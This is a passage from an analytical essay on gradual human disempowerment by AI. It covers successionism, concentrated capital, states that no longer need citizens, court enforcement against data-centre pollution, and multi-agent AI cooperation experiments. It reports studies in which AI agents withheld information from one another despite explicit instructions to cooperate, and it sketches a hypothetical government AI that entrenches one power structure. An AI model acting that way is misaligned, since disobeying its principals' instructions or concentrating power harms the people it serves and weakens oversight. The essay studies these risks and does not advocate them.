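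A small industry can still win political fights. American farms produce less than 1 per cent of national output, yet they receive billions of dollars in subsidies, partly because few people lose much from any one subsidy. A healthcare lobby might win low-cost protection of the air and water in the same way, but it would have a much harder time stopping machine companies from buying land they badly wanted. Critch's plan could therefore protect people for longer if it began while human industries were still large and used their influence to pass lasting laws.

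### The majority who would object

Another reply to Critch's 2024 argument was that people who would strongly oppose extinction hold a large majority of economic and political power. On this view, the main obstacle is getting people to agree that they are heading for extinction, and then on which policies would prevent it. AI that helps people reason and forecast could speed up both. The commenter would normally worry that such help might come too late, but in Critch's scenario people have advanced AI for many years while the danger grows.

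This is a good answer to a minority that openly wants humanity gone. Successionists would do better to keep everyone else unsure of the danger. For decades, tobacco companies disputed the evidence that smoking kills, and many of their customers kept smoking even though they wanted to live. A company draining a region's groundwater could likewise pay for research that blamed the weather. The deception would be harder if every farmer and official could ask an honest AI adviser to check the figures.

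Agreeing on the remedy is harder, because honest advisers cannot remove a conflict of interest. Two owners may both accept that farmland is disappearing, but each may want the other to stop building on it.

### When a few people own almost everything

The majority reply also depends on how many people hold the power. The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) that full automation would concentrate ownership to an extreme degree unless governments taxed capital heavily. At present, capital needs workers to use it. A third hammer adds little when a worker has only two hands, so as the rich accumulate more capital, each unit earns less and wages rise. Once robots can do the work, extra capital stays useful and this check on inequality disappears.

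Wealth would then go to those who start richest, save most and earn the highest returns. As in Christiano's savings example, an owner who saved less than the others would gradually lose her share. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes an earlier argument that AI advisers would earn everyone the same return, so shares of wealth would stay fixed. Trammell and Patel expect the shares to diverge, partly because small investors cannot buy into many of the fastest-growing private companies.

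Ownership is already very unequal. Trammell and Patel give these figures for shares in public companies held by American households in 2023:

| Households, ranked by wealth | Share of stocks |
|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54% |
| Next 9% | 39% |
| Next 40% | 6% |
| Poorest 50% | 1% |

Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, doubts that the owners could keep such fortunes. Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions* summarises his argument that property laws would not stay stable alongside an AI that can do everything. He thinks an AI catastrophe is more likely than a world of capital hoarders. If he is right, the wishes of rich owners would offer little protection, because their AI systems would have no need to obey them.

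If property lasts, concentration makes the owners' personal opinions matter much more. Suppose each owner has a 5 per cent chance of being a successionist, and all own equal amounts. With thousands of owners, opponents of extinction will almost certainly hold about 95 per cent of the wealth. With ten, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one is a successionist, but only about a one in 360,000 chance that successionists hold most of the wealth. With a single owner, there is a 5 per cent chance that a successionist owns everything. The true chance for each owner could be higher than 5 per cent if the largest fortunes go to AI developers and Critch is right about their views.

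Concentrated ownership also has an advantage, because a few owners can reach a deal more easily than thousands of companies. An owner of a tenth of all industry who cleans up her factories removes about a tenth of the pollution, so she gains far more from acting than a company responsible for 0.1 per cent of it. If ten such owners wanted to keep the Earth habitable, they could probably do so.

But the owners might not need a habitable Earth. Suppose a sealed habitat with its own air, water and food costs $10 million per person. An owner could house herself and 999 relatives, friends and staff for $10 billion. If the economy had grown to 100 times its present size and she received a tenth of its income, she would earn that much in about five minutes. Housing eight billion people this way would cost $80 quadrillion, or eight years of that economy's output. She could secure her own survival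 long before most people were safe, and she would then have much less reason to bargain with the other owners over the air outside.

Most people would then depend on the owners' kindness. At Greenblatt's estimate of about $125 per person a year, one kind owner could feed everyone for 0.1 per cent of her income if food prices stayed the same, but she could not keep the air breathable by herself if the other nine owners ruined it. An indifferent group of owners could therefore kill billions of people whom a generous owner was willing to support. Humanity would still survive in the habitats for as long as the habitats kept working.

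Owners and governments might come to see a large population as a threat. Trammell and Patel suggest that people could keep some political power without working if they could still cause destruction, for example by releasing an engineered virus. A co-author of the 2025 paper on gradual disempowerment answered that viruses mostly endanger humans, and matter less to a state that runs on machines. If the threat did work, the state would have a reason to prefer a smaller population that it could guard more easily. That would be terrible for nearly everyone alive, but the state would still keep some people.

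For the species to die out, the last owners would have to stop needing air and food, or stop caring whether anyone else had them. Some owners may be trusts or foundations rather than people. Trammell and Patel expect a growing share of income to go to those that commit to spending slowly. American foundations generally have to spend 5 per cent of their assets a year, but one that earned several times as much would still grow quickly. A foundation does not need air or food, and its founder could have instructed it to spread intelligence through the galaxy.

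People might also expect to stop being biological. Altman said in 2016 that he would love to have his brain uploaded to a computer, according to Truthdig, and he later signed up with a company that hopes to preserve brains for this purpose. Torres (2026) argues in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* that many people in the technology industry reject successionism but want to become digital themselves. An owner who expects to become digital could care deeply about her own survival and still see no need for farmland. Nobody can yet upload a human mind, so for now even the richest owners need breathable air, as everyone else does.

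## Courts, votes and taxes once people supply no labour or force

Owners who want breathable air could ask the government to stop other companies from ruining it. Most of the remedies in this dispute likewise depend on officials enforcing a law, a tax or a court order. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments have enforced such measures for ordinary people largely because they needed those people, and that AI could end the need.

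### Why states have looked after their citizens

In their account, voting is only part of what keeps a state serving its citizens' interests. The state also needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices and fight its wars, and it relies on most of them to obey the law without being forced to. Even a dictator needs people for his security forces. They can refuse to shoot, and if he treats their families badly enough, they can overthrow him or let someone else do it.

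AI could weaken each of these ties. Once it does most of the work, taxes on the companies that use it can replace taxes on wages. A government with automated police would not depend on officers who might refuse to act against their own relatives, and better surveillance might let it stop a protest before it starts. If AI systems draft and interpret the laws, people may need AI to understand them. Kulveit and colleagues think that elections might well continue, but that politicians would have less to lose by ignoring voters.

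A government could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income, which would keep people fed when wages end. But Kulveit and colleagues warn that citizens would then depend on the government for money, reversing the old relationship. A government funded by its citizens' taxes has to keep them productive and reasonably cooperative. If it handed out AI profits instead, it could cut off a troublesome citizen and lose nothing.

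Drago and Laine's *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), an essay on AI and political power, makes the related argument that governments have less to gain from investing in people when AI can do their work. Suppose 13 years of school cost $130,000 and the government takes a quarter of what people earn. Ignoring interest, the schooling pays for itself if it raises a pupil's lifetime earnings by $520,000. If AI does all the work, schooling doesn't raise earnings at all, and the government never gets its money back.

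Drago and Laine named the "intelligence curse" after the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow slowly and stay poor. They suggest watching where governments get their revenue. In 2022 taxes on companies supplied 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30 per cent in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine think the curse will be taking hold when the revenue of rich countries looks more like that of the oil states.

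Fabien Roger, replying to a paper by Kulveit and colleagues, couldn't see what would stop a politician from winning an election by pointing out that everyone was starving while the country built gold statues to AI gods. In the same discussion, a co-author of the paper imagined a government that uses a slightly superhuman AI. Officials disagree about whether it should serve world peace or the national interest, so they give it a confused mix of both. Rival factions keep editing its instructions, and it ends up promoting the growth of one power structure while most people permanently lose their influence.

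A government could plausibly drift that way, but Roger's starving voters would still outnumber everyone else. Whether they could save themselves depends on whether the state's machines would still obey the winner of an election.

### Revolt, war and the vote

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), argued that nineteenth-century rulers extended the vote because they feared revolution. Rulers facing unrest could promise to tax the rich and help the poor, but people knew they could break that promise once the unrest ended. The vote was much harder to take back, so rulers offered that instead. If this is right, rulers whose automated police could stop any uprising would have had no reason to offer it.

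Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck tested the theory on Britain's Reform Act of 1832 in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (2015). In the Swing riots, which began in 1830, farm workers smashed the threshing machines that were taking their winter work. Aidt and Franck counted the riots within 10 kilometres of each of 244 English constituencies and found that those with more rioting nearby elected more supporters of reform in 1831. Aidt and Peter Jensen's *Workers of the World, Unite!* (2014) similarly found that European governments between 1820 and 1938 were more likely to extend the vote after revolutionary events in neighbouring countries.

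Fear may not have been the only reason Britain's elite extended the vote. Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argued in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (2004) that much of the ruling class wanted a larger electorate because they would benefit from it. Politicians could buy a few voters with favours, but to win over a large number they had to offer things like clean water and sewers, which the rich also needed in crowded cities. On this account, the poor gained the vote partly because they shared an interest with people who already had it.

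Military service also helped people win the vote and heavier taxes on the rich. In 1918 Britain gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and to many women over 30, which raised the electorate from about 8 million to 21 million. Parliament also let younger soldiers vote, and barred most conscientious objectors from voting for five years. In *Democracy, War, and Wealth* (2012), Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage compared inheritance taxes in 19 countries from 1816 to 2000. Countries that raised mass armies taxed large inheritances much more heavily, while extending the vote made little difference.

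The argument about AI also depends on people losing their rights when the original reason for granting them goes away, and the record on that is more reassuring. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, largely because it was drafting 18-year-olds for Vietnam. It ended the draft two years later and has never raised the voting age. Also in 1971, Swiss men voted by about two to one to let women vote in national elections, although only men had to serve in the army. But both governments still needed their citizens' work and taxes, so these cases show only that people can gain or keep the vote without having to serve in the military.

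Drago and Laine give an older example from research by MacInnes and colleagues. Bronze was so scarce that only a small class of chariot-riding warriors could fight with it, and that class dominated everyone else. Iron was common enough to arm a large part of the population, so mass infantry replaced the chariots and inequality fell. Automated weapons might reverse this if only a few people could afford or command them, and a country that preferred to rely on human soldiers might lose its next war.

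### States that live on oil

Oil states are the closest existing match for a government that doesn't need its citizens' taxes. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. The more a country depended on oil exports, the less democratic it tended to be, even after he allowed for differences such as income. He suggested that oil governments tax people lightly, so people demand less say in government, and that they can afford both patronage and police.

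Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) that oil states might differ from other countries for reasons unrelated to oil. In Ross's comparison, a country that was already a dictatorship before anyone drilled there would look like evidence that oil harms democracy. Haber and Menaldo instead followed individual countries over time, with data going back as far as 1800, to see whether each became less democratic as it relied more on oil or minerals. They found no such effect in the long run, and if anything the countries became more democratic.

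Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the long-run data were misleading. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in poor countries, so governments had little oil money to fund themselves. Governments then took over the industry. When Andersen and Ross looked at the later years separately, they found that oil did make dictatorships less likely to become democracies.

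The later period is the better guide to a government funded by AI profits. But the evidence that oil keeps dictators in power is much stronger than the evidence that it brings down democracies. Drago and Laine cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti (2019), in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway had been a stable democracy for decades when it found oil, and it has since saved more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person.

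Dictators also vary greatly in how they treat their people. Drago and Laine cite the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Each country earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's circle kept the money. Eibl and Hertog think rulers such as Oman's built welfare states because they feared revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that this fear would last once a government had automated surveillance and drones, and they note that a ruler who gives in can change his mind later.

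Nigeria's government relied on oil for most of its revenue for decades, and spills ruined farmland and creeks in Ogoniland, a farming and fishing region in the Niger Delta. Most of the oil money went to people who lived elsewhere and did not drink the local water. In 2011 the United Nations Environment Programme found wells in one community with more than 900 times the recommended limit of benzene, which causes cancer, and estimated that a full clean-up could take 25 to 30 years.

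A state can neglect people it doesn't need, and let companies poison them, without anyone wanting them dead. But the rulers of oil states still want food and clean water for themselves and their families, and these rulers have all depended on human soldiers to stay in power.

### People who keep rights without power

Governments pay pensions to hundreds of millions of retired people who do no work and could not overpower the police. Their votes may not be the reason. *Do Democracies Have Different Public Policies than Nondemocracies?* (Casey Mulligan, Ricard Gil and Xavier Sala-i-Martin, 2004) compared 142 countries between 1960 and 1990 and found that dictatorships spent about as much on pensions as similar democracies did. Workers under both kinds of government have parents to support and expect to grow old themselves, which gives them reasons to care about pensions that an AI system does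 not have.

Children cannot vote in any country, and this seems to put them at a disadvantage. In *Children and the Elderly* (1984), the demographer Samuel Preston found that 16 per cent of American children under 14 were poor in 1970, compared with 24 per cent of people over 65. By 1982 the rate had risen to 23 per cent for children and fallen to 15 per cent for older people, who had used their votes to defend their benefits.

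Children do better when people who care about them gain power. Grant Miller's *Women's Suffrage, Political Responsiveness, and Child Survival in American History* (2008) compared American states, which gave women the vote in different years. Soon after each state did so, its politicians spent more on public health, and child deaths fell by 8 to 15 per cent. The children benefited from their mothers' new power without gaining any themselves. Aligned AI advisers might represent powerless people in a similar way, as long as someone in power had told them to.

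Severely disabled people often cannot work, fight or vote, and many countries now give them a legal right to care. But in Nazi Germany, doctors and officials gassed about 70,000 patients from hospitals and care homes between January 1940 and August 1941, partly to save money and free beds. Relatives and clergy protested, most openly the Catholic bishop Clemens von Galen, and Hitler stopped the gassing, probably because he feared losing public support during the war. Staff kept killing patients more quietly, by starvation and overdose. The patients had what little protection they did because the regime still needed the public, as Kulveit and colleagues would predict.

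### Treaty lands

Native American nations, unlike pensioners, had land that other people wanted. The United States kept breaking its promises to them for decades after it removed the Cherokees. In 1868 it signed a treaty that reserved the Black Hills of South Dakota for the Sioux and barred further sales of their land unless three-quarters of the adult men agreed. Prospectors found gold there in 1874. Congress took the hills in 1877, although only about a tenth of the men had signed an agreement to give them up.

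The Sioux eventually won in court, but the remedy was again money for something they did not want to sell. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of $17.1 million plus a century's interest, which came to more than $100 million. The Sioux refused the award because they wanted the land, and the money has since grown to well over $1 billion in a government account.

Elsewhere the government divided reservations into private plots and sold what it called the surplus. Native Americans held 138 million acres in 1887 and 48 million in 1934. *Effects of Land Dispossession and Forced Migration on Indigenous Peoples in North America* (Farrell et al., 2021) compared the historical territories of Native nations with what they hold now and put the loss at 98.9 per cent. The remaining land has more extreme heat and is less likely to lie above oil or gas.

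Courts did eventually enforce some treaties. In 1974 a federal judge ruled that treaties from the 1850s entitled tribes in Washington State to half the salmon catch. State officials resisted, so the judge took over much of the management of the fishery. By then the tribes had a strong ally in the federal government, which had brought the case for them, and their members had been citizens and voters for 50 years.

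### Aristocrats after the Industrial Revolution

Beren Millidge's *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* (2025) uses European aristocrats as a warning to people who expect to live off their property. The aristocrats entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the land and firm control of politics, and they had the sort of capital that factories and railways needed. Within one or two centuries they were a minor force. Millidge thinks they stayed with land, which brought familiar, modest returns, while industrialists who had started with a small loan kept reinvesting much higher profits.

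British landowners suffered again when food prices fell in the late nineteenth century. The Adam Smith Institute's *Expropriating the rich* quotes Taylor (2021), who found that the loss of income led a significant share of aristocratic men to marry American heiresses.

One reader of Millidge's essay thought the example of the nobility supported the opposite conclusion, because their heirs are still very rich on average. Others replied that this counts only the survivors and leaves out the French royal family, the Qing dynasty and most of the 3 to 4 million nobles in eighteenth-century Europe, few of whose descendants live off land today. Matthew Barnett, in a reply to Kulveit and colleagues, said that a class can lose power without its members becoming worse off. Some aristocrats became industrialists and did very well.

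For *Intergenerational Wealth Mobility in England, 1858–2012* (2015), Gregory Clark and Neil Cummins followed 18,869 people with rare surnames and recorded what they left when they died. Each generation kept about 70 to 75 per cent of its parents' advantage, measured on a logarithmic scale. At that rate, a family that starts with 10 times the average wealth still has 1.5 to 1.7 times the average after five generations. These were rich families in general, not only nobles, but the figures suggest that British aristocrats lost their lead gradually and did not end up poor.

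Barnett is therefore probably right about Britain, and his critics are probably right about France and Russia. Even in Britain, though, aristocrats could learn to run a factory, marry into new money or take a job, and people may not have similar options once AI does the work.

### Why some groups kept more than others

| Group | Did the enforcers belong to the same society? | What did others want from the group? | Who gained by protecting it? |
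|---|---|---|---|
| Pensioners | Yes | Lower taxes | Their families and future pensioners |
| Children | Yes | Lower taxes | Parents, and states that wanted workers |
| Disabled people in Nazi Germany | Yes | Money and hospital beds | Relatives and churches, who had little power |
| Native Americans in the nineteenth century | No | Land and gold | Nobody strong enough |
| The Ogoni in Nigeria | Partly | Oil | Few people in power |
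| British aristocrats | Yes | Political power | Other owners of property |

Belonging to the same society as the enforcers helps, but it did not save the patients in Germany. Groups that others paid to support usually did better than groups that were obstacles to what others wanted. The last column fits the outcomes best, but it is easy to find a pattern in six cases chosen with their outcomes already known.

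People in a production web would do badly on the first two tests, because machines might do the enforcing and people would occupy farmland and use water that companies wanted. Their best hope would be the third test, because any powerful people who remained would need a habitable planet too. That shared need would protect the air better than the food supply, since a ruler breathes the same air as everyone else but can eat well while solar panels cover most of the country's farmland. The history of powerless groups therefore gives more reason to fear mass starvation than human extinction.

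### What courts do now

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' highest court, gave a unanimous opinion on what countries must do about climate change. The judges said that international law requires every country to use its best efforts to prevent serious harm to the climate, including by regulating private companies. A country that fails to act, for example by continuing to license or subsidise fossil fuels, may be breaking the law and may owe compensation. The judges also said that a country can be responsible for its own share of the damage even though many countries cause it together.

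That last point would matter in a production web, where thousands of companies might each cause a tiny part of the harm. But the opinion is advisory. Even when the court gives a binding judgment, a country that wins can only ask the UN Security Council to enforce it, and the United States blocked such a request from Nicaragua with its veto in 1986. Of the five countries with a veto, only the United Kingdom accepts the court's authority over disputes in general. The court therefore cannot force the great powers on which Shulman relies to protect the climate, even though they could do so.

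National courts have more power. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court ordered the government to cut greenhouse gas emissions to 25 per cent below their 1990 level by the end of 2020. The government accepted the order and narrowly met the target, partly because the pandemic reduced emissions.

A court in Mississippi is now dealing with a lawsuit over pollution from gas turbines that power AI data centres. Elon Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceXAI, runs the turbines for its data centres around Memphis, Tennessee. The first site had up to 35 turbines, which the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, said were operating without permits. The company later removed 20 and obtained permits for the rest, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit Against Elon Musk's AI*. For its second data centre, Colossus 2, it put turbines just across the state line in Southaven,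 Mississippi. The state regulator told the company that these needed no permits because they were on trailers and therefore mobile and temporary.

The NAACP sued xAI in April 2026 under the Clean Air Act, which lets private citizens sue polluters. In June the US Justice Department asked the judge, Debra Brown, to dismiss the case. It argued that the suit threatened national security because the armed forces had used xAI's Grok model in operations in Iran, as Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit* reports.

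On 19 October, Brown refused the Trump administration's request to dismiss the lawsuit. She found that Congress meant people to be able to sue even when federal and state governments decline to enforce the Act (Mississippi Today, *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI*, 2026). On 30 October, she also refused xAI's request to dismiss it and ruled that the turbines were not mobile sources (The Vanguard USA, *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*, 2026). She had not yet decided whether xAI broke the law or whether to order the turbines off while the case continued. Setty (2026) reported on 30 November, in *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit*, that the federal government had asked for permission to appeal.

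The rulings are good evidence that citizens can still get a hearing against a company that their government wants to protect. But the number of turbines the company had in Southaven rose from at least 27 in the week before the NAACP sued to 69 by the time of Brown's October rulings. TecnoAndroid's *SpaceXAI, la causa NAACP sulle turbine a gas va avanti* (2026) reports that the company says it will remove them by July 2027, when a permanent plant with 41 permitted turbines is due to replace them. By then the people living nearby will have breathed the exhaust for well over a year, even if they win. An industry that doubled every few months could do far more damage while lawyers argued over who was allowed to sue.

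The fines may be too small to matter. The company also started building on about 30 acres in Southaven without the required water-protection permits. La Nación's *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges* reports that the penalty is $25,000 a day and that the company expects to pay up to $6.1 million. It plans to spend $20 billion on the data centre, so the fine would add about 0.03 per cent to the cost. The Clean Air Act allows much larger penalties, about €107,000 a day for each violation. If Brown treated each of the 69 turbines as a separate violation, the bill could reach €2.7 billion a year.

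State officials have not changed course either. The regulator told Mississippi Today that it was not a party to the case and that Brown's order did not bind it.

### Who would carry out the judgment

Judges have no soldiers of their own. When the governor of Arkansas defied the federal courts in 1957 by using the National Guard to keep nine black students out of a school in Little Rock, President Eisenhower sent about 1,000 paratroopers to escort them in. In Mississippi, US marshals would normally enforce Judge Brown's orders. They work for the Justice Department, which tried to end the case, though nothing suggests that they would disobey her. She could also fine the company daily until it complied, and its bank would probably pay the fines on her order.

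Each of these steps relies on people obeying a court, sometimes against their employer's wishes. People in uniform have also refused to act against a crowd. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig in East Germany, past some 8,000 police, soldiers and militiamen. Nobody fired, and the Berlin Wall fell a month later. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied 323 campaigns against governments and occupiers between 1900 and 2006. Peaceful campaigns succeeded about half the time and violent ones about a quarter of the time, partly because peaceful crowds more often persuaded soldiers and officials to change sides.

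Protesters could not win over an automated police force in this way, but it would also have no prejudices of its own, and nobody could bribe it. Whether it obeyed the law would depend on who could change its instructions. If it did, it would shut down a polluting factory as readily as it would arrest a burglar, and it would have kept settlers off Cherokee land if a court had ordered it to.

If the president alone could instruct the police robots, a court order would take effect only if he chose to enforce it. A legislature could instead require the robots to act on any valid court order, and to accept new instructions only if the government, the courts and the legislature all approved them. It would have to pass that law while it still had human police to enforce it. Inspectors would need to check that nobody had secretly built in another chain of command. The police would also need a source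 of power, software and spare parts outside the control of the companies they might have to close. Otherwise, a company that made the robots' batteries could resist a court order to close its factory by cutting off their supply.

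## Whether AI systems serve their owners when they deal with one another

If courts, police forces and companies all came to rely on AI, their systems would deal mostly with one another. To keep the Earth habitable, each system would have to be aligned with its own principal, and the systems would have to bargain well enough to reach deals that kept all their principals alive. Christiano accepted in 2021 that an aligned system isn't automatically good at bargaining. Critch's story of boards that drop their check-ins depends on systems that obey their boards but cannot reach a deal.

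### Two mostly aligned systems

One of Critch's readers suggested that two AI systems could ruin the Earth together even if each gave human values a weight of 0.9 and resources a weight of 0.1. The reader didn't specify payoffs, but some payoffs would produce this result.

Suppose human welfare is worth 10 on an undamaged Earth, 5 if one system grabs every resource it can, and 0 if both do, because everyone dies. There are 100 units of resources. The systems hold 50 each if they make the same choice, and a system that grabs alone gets all 100. Each system's score is:

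0.9 × human welfare + 0.1 × its own resources

If both hold back, each scores 9 + 5 = 14.

| | B holds back | B grabs |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A 14, B 14 | A 4.5, B 14.5 |
| A grabs | A 14.5, B 4.5 | A 5, B 5 |

Whatever B does, A scores half a point more by grabbing, and the same is true for B. So both grab, everybody dies, and each system gets 5 points instead of the 14 it could have had.

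The result depends on the units. Human welfare runs from 0 to 10 and resources from 0 to 100, so even with a weight of 0.9 on human welfare, the difference between human ruin and full welfare is worth 9 points to a system, while the full range of resources is worth 10. If both ran from 0 to 10, no payoffs could make ruin the only equilibrium. One system would have to gain by grabbing resources first, and the other by following. Each could gain at most 1 point in resources, but the two steps together would destroy human welfare worth 9 points to each system.

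The next table shows how much a system gains by grabbing after various changes. With 100 systems, each causes a hundredth of the damage and still gains 50 units of resources by grabbing.

| Change | Gain from grabbing, whatever the others do |
|---|---|
| None | +0.5 |
| Resources also run from 0 to 10 | −4 |
| Weight on human values rises to 0.95 | −2.25 |
| A system that grabs pays a fine of 10 units | −0.5 |
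| 100 systems | +4.9 |
| 100 systems, weight on human values of 0.95 | +2.4 |
| 100 systems, fine of 50 units | −0.1 |

Slightly better alignment is enough when there are two systems, but with 100 the weight on human values would have to exceed 0.998, because each system causes so little of the damage. This supports Critch's warning against treating a number close to 1 as if it were 1. A fine that takes back everything a system took works for any number of systems.

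Conditional commitments of the kind Kosoy hoped aligned AI would design can also prevent the disaster. If two systems could check each other's promises to hold back, each would score 14 instead of 5.

Repeated dealings also encourage restraint, as long as the damage in each round is small enough to undo. A system that grabs this month gains half a point, but if the other system then grabs every month afterwards, the first loses 9 points in each of those months. It would do better to hold back even if it cared about each month only 6 per cent as much as the month before.

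Another reader asked why an automated chief executive wouldn't foresee the problem, propose a deal to its board and then take the deal to other companies, many of which would also be seeking one. Researchers have begun to test whether AI systems do anything like this.

### Sharing a fishery

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five AI agents share a resource. In one version, the resource is a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month every agent privately chooses its catch, learns what the others took and can talk to them. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons, so the agents can take 10 tons each per month indefinitely. If they take 12 each, the lake holds 80 tons in the second month and 40 in the third, when they empty it. In another version, closer to Critch's story, the agents own factories that pollute a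 shared river.

Piatti and colleagues ran each model five times in each of three versions. Most models never kept the resource going for the full 12 months. The best, OpenAI's GPT-4o, did so in 53 per cent of its runs. The rate fell to 33 per cent when a newcomer told to care only about its own profit joined four agents that had already had three months to reach an understanding.

Letting the agents talk to one another reduced overuse by 21 per cent. Most failures seemed to happen because the agents did not work out how their catches would affect the lake over time. Groups lasted significantly longer when the researchers prompted each agent to consider what would happen if everyone did the same. The 2024 results are therefore weak evidence about today's models, which are much better at working out consequences.

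However, better reasoning doesn't always produce more cooperation. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) tested models in public goods games, where players choose how much to put into a common pot that grows and is then split equally. With four players and a pot that doubles, a player who puts in $1 gets back 50 cents, while the other three receive $1.50 between them. In these experiments, players could also pay to punish others. Models built for reasoning more often refused to pay for punishment and relied on what others put in, according to a summary in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026). They and their groups ended up with less.

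Long memories can also do harm. In one test in *The Memory Curse* (2026), six models played the prisoner's dilemma without reasoning first. One of them, GPT-OSS-20B, cooperated 99 per cent of the time when it could see one earlier round, but only 25 per cent of the time when it could see 80. The other five cooperated almost every time with either length of history. A system that ran a company for years would have a very long record of past dealings, so its owners would want to know whether a long history made it less cooperative.

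The payoffs for 100 systems suggest that the number of agents matters too. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) models a shared resource, such as a forest, from which a greedy agent takes twice as much as a restrained one. If all 200 agents in a group are restrained, the forest grows back completely. If one is greedy, it doubles its income and the forest is only 0.25 per cent smaller in the next round. If half are greedy, the forest shrinks to 62.5 per cent of its full size, and if all of them are, it disappears for good.

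In a newer version of the fishery, described in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents write laws as short computer programs and vote on them. The laws can penalise large catches, move resources between agents or expel a member. The agents readily drafted laws that would have saved the group, but then voted them down. More time to reason helped somewhat, as did a stock of resources at the start.

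This is partly what Critch would expect, since the agents knew of a remedy and did not adopt it. But many of the rejected laws would have expelled a member, and in the harshest setting the lake could not feed all five agents. Refusing to sacrifice a member is different from refusing to stop polluting. A collapse is a bargaining failure only if the group could have done better, so *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), a study of agents that share an energy supply, also calculates whether a planner acting for the whole group could have kept the supply going. In the production web, such a planner could prevent the collapse, because a law against ruining rivers would not require any company to shut down.

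### Agents that withhold free help

Agents can also fail to cooperate when they have nothing to bargain over. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), Yadav, Black and Sourbut gave tasks to ten copies of the same model. Each task needed four pieces of information, most of which other agents held. Agents lost nothing by sending a piece, and the researchers told every agent to cooperate and maximise the group's total revenue. Agents that asked for everything they needed, answered every request and handed in their work on time could complete about 204 tasks in 20 rounds.

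To find out why groups fell short, the researchers let software take over part of the work. In one test, the software answered every request, so the agents only had to ask and hand in their tasks. In another, it made all the requests, so the agents mainly had to reply. The table gives the results for four of the eight models, as percentages of the 204 tasks.

| Model | Agents do everything | Software answers requests | Software makes requests |
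|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 17% | 95% | 15% |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 50% | 92% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 80% | 91% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 89% | 99% |

The o3 agents could do the job, since they reached 95 per cent when they didn't depend on one another's replies. They did badly because they withheld or delayed information. The reasoning that agents wrote before acting suggests that some of this was deliberate, although a model's written reasoning may not be the actual cause of its choices.

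This is an alignment failure, because the agents had clear instructions and gained nothing by disobeying them. A small bonus for sharing made such models cooperate. Yadav and colleagues found almost no relationship between a model's general ability and its group's performance, though eight models are too few to rule one out. All eight date from 2025, and developers have since released much more capable ones.

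### Markets run by agents

Companies in a production web would deal with one another mainly as buyers and sellers. Microsoft researchers simulated a market of this kind in *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025). Agents for up to 100 customers dealt with agents for 300 businesses, such as Mexican restaurants. Each customer's agent had to find a business that met all the customer's requirements at the lowest price.

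When the researchers gave the agents the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers. When agents had to search for themselves, increasing the number of search results from three to 100 reduced the benefit to customers by 65 per cent for agents running Claude Sonnet 4 and by 4 per cent for those running GPT-4o.

The agents also chose the first offer they received between 60 and 100 per cent of the time and almost never chose the third, so answering quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage of having a better offer. Bansal and colleagues attribute customers' losses to the agents' mistakes, not misaligned incentives. Such mistakes could still put pressure on Critch's boards. A supplier whose AI paused to ask the directors about farmland would answer second and lose the contract, even if the customer would have preferred its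 offer.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market for real goods that the company ran with 69 employees. The employees told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, and their agents then traded for a week without consulting them. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one in which an agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had.

In parallel simulated markets, Anthropic randomly gave some people its smallest model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of the more capable Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus got about $2.68 more as a seller and paid about $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. A broken bicycle sold for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku. Yet people rated the deals as equally fair whichever model had made them. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference.

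Nothing suggests that the Haiku agents were disloyal, but their owners got worse deals and didn't notice. Even a small disadvantage could add up over many years. Suppose two equal companies would each grow by 10 per cent a year, but one negotiates so badly that it grows by 9 per cent and its rival by 11. After 50 years, it will be 40 per cent of its rival's size. This transfers wealth from some owners to others, and endangers the Earth only if the winners care less than the losers about keeping it habitable. The experiment was also an easy case for the agents, because the traders were colleagues who had volunteered and had little reason to cheat.

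### Price-fixing without instructions

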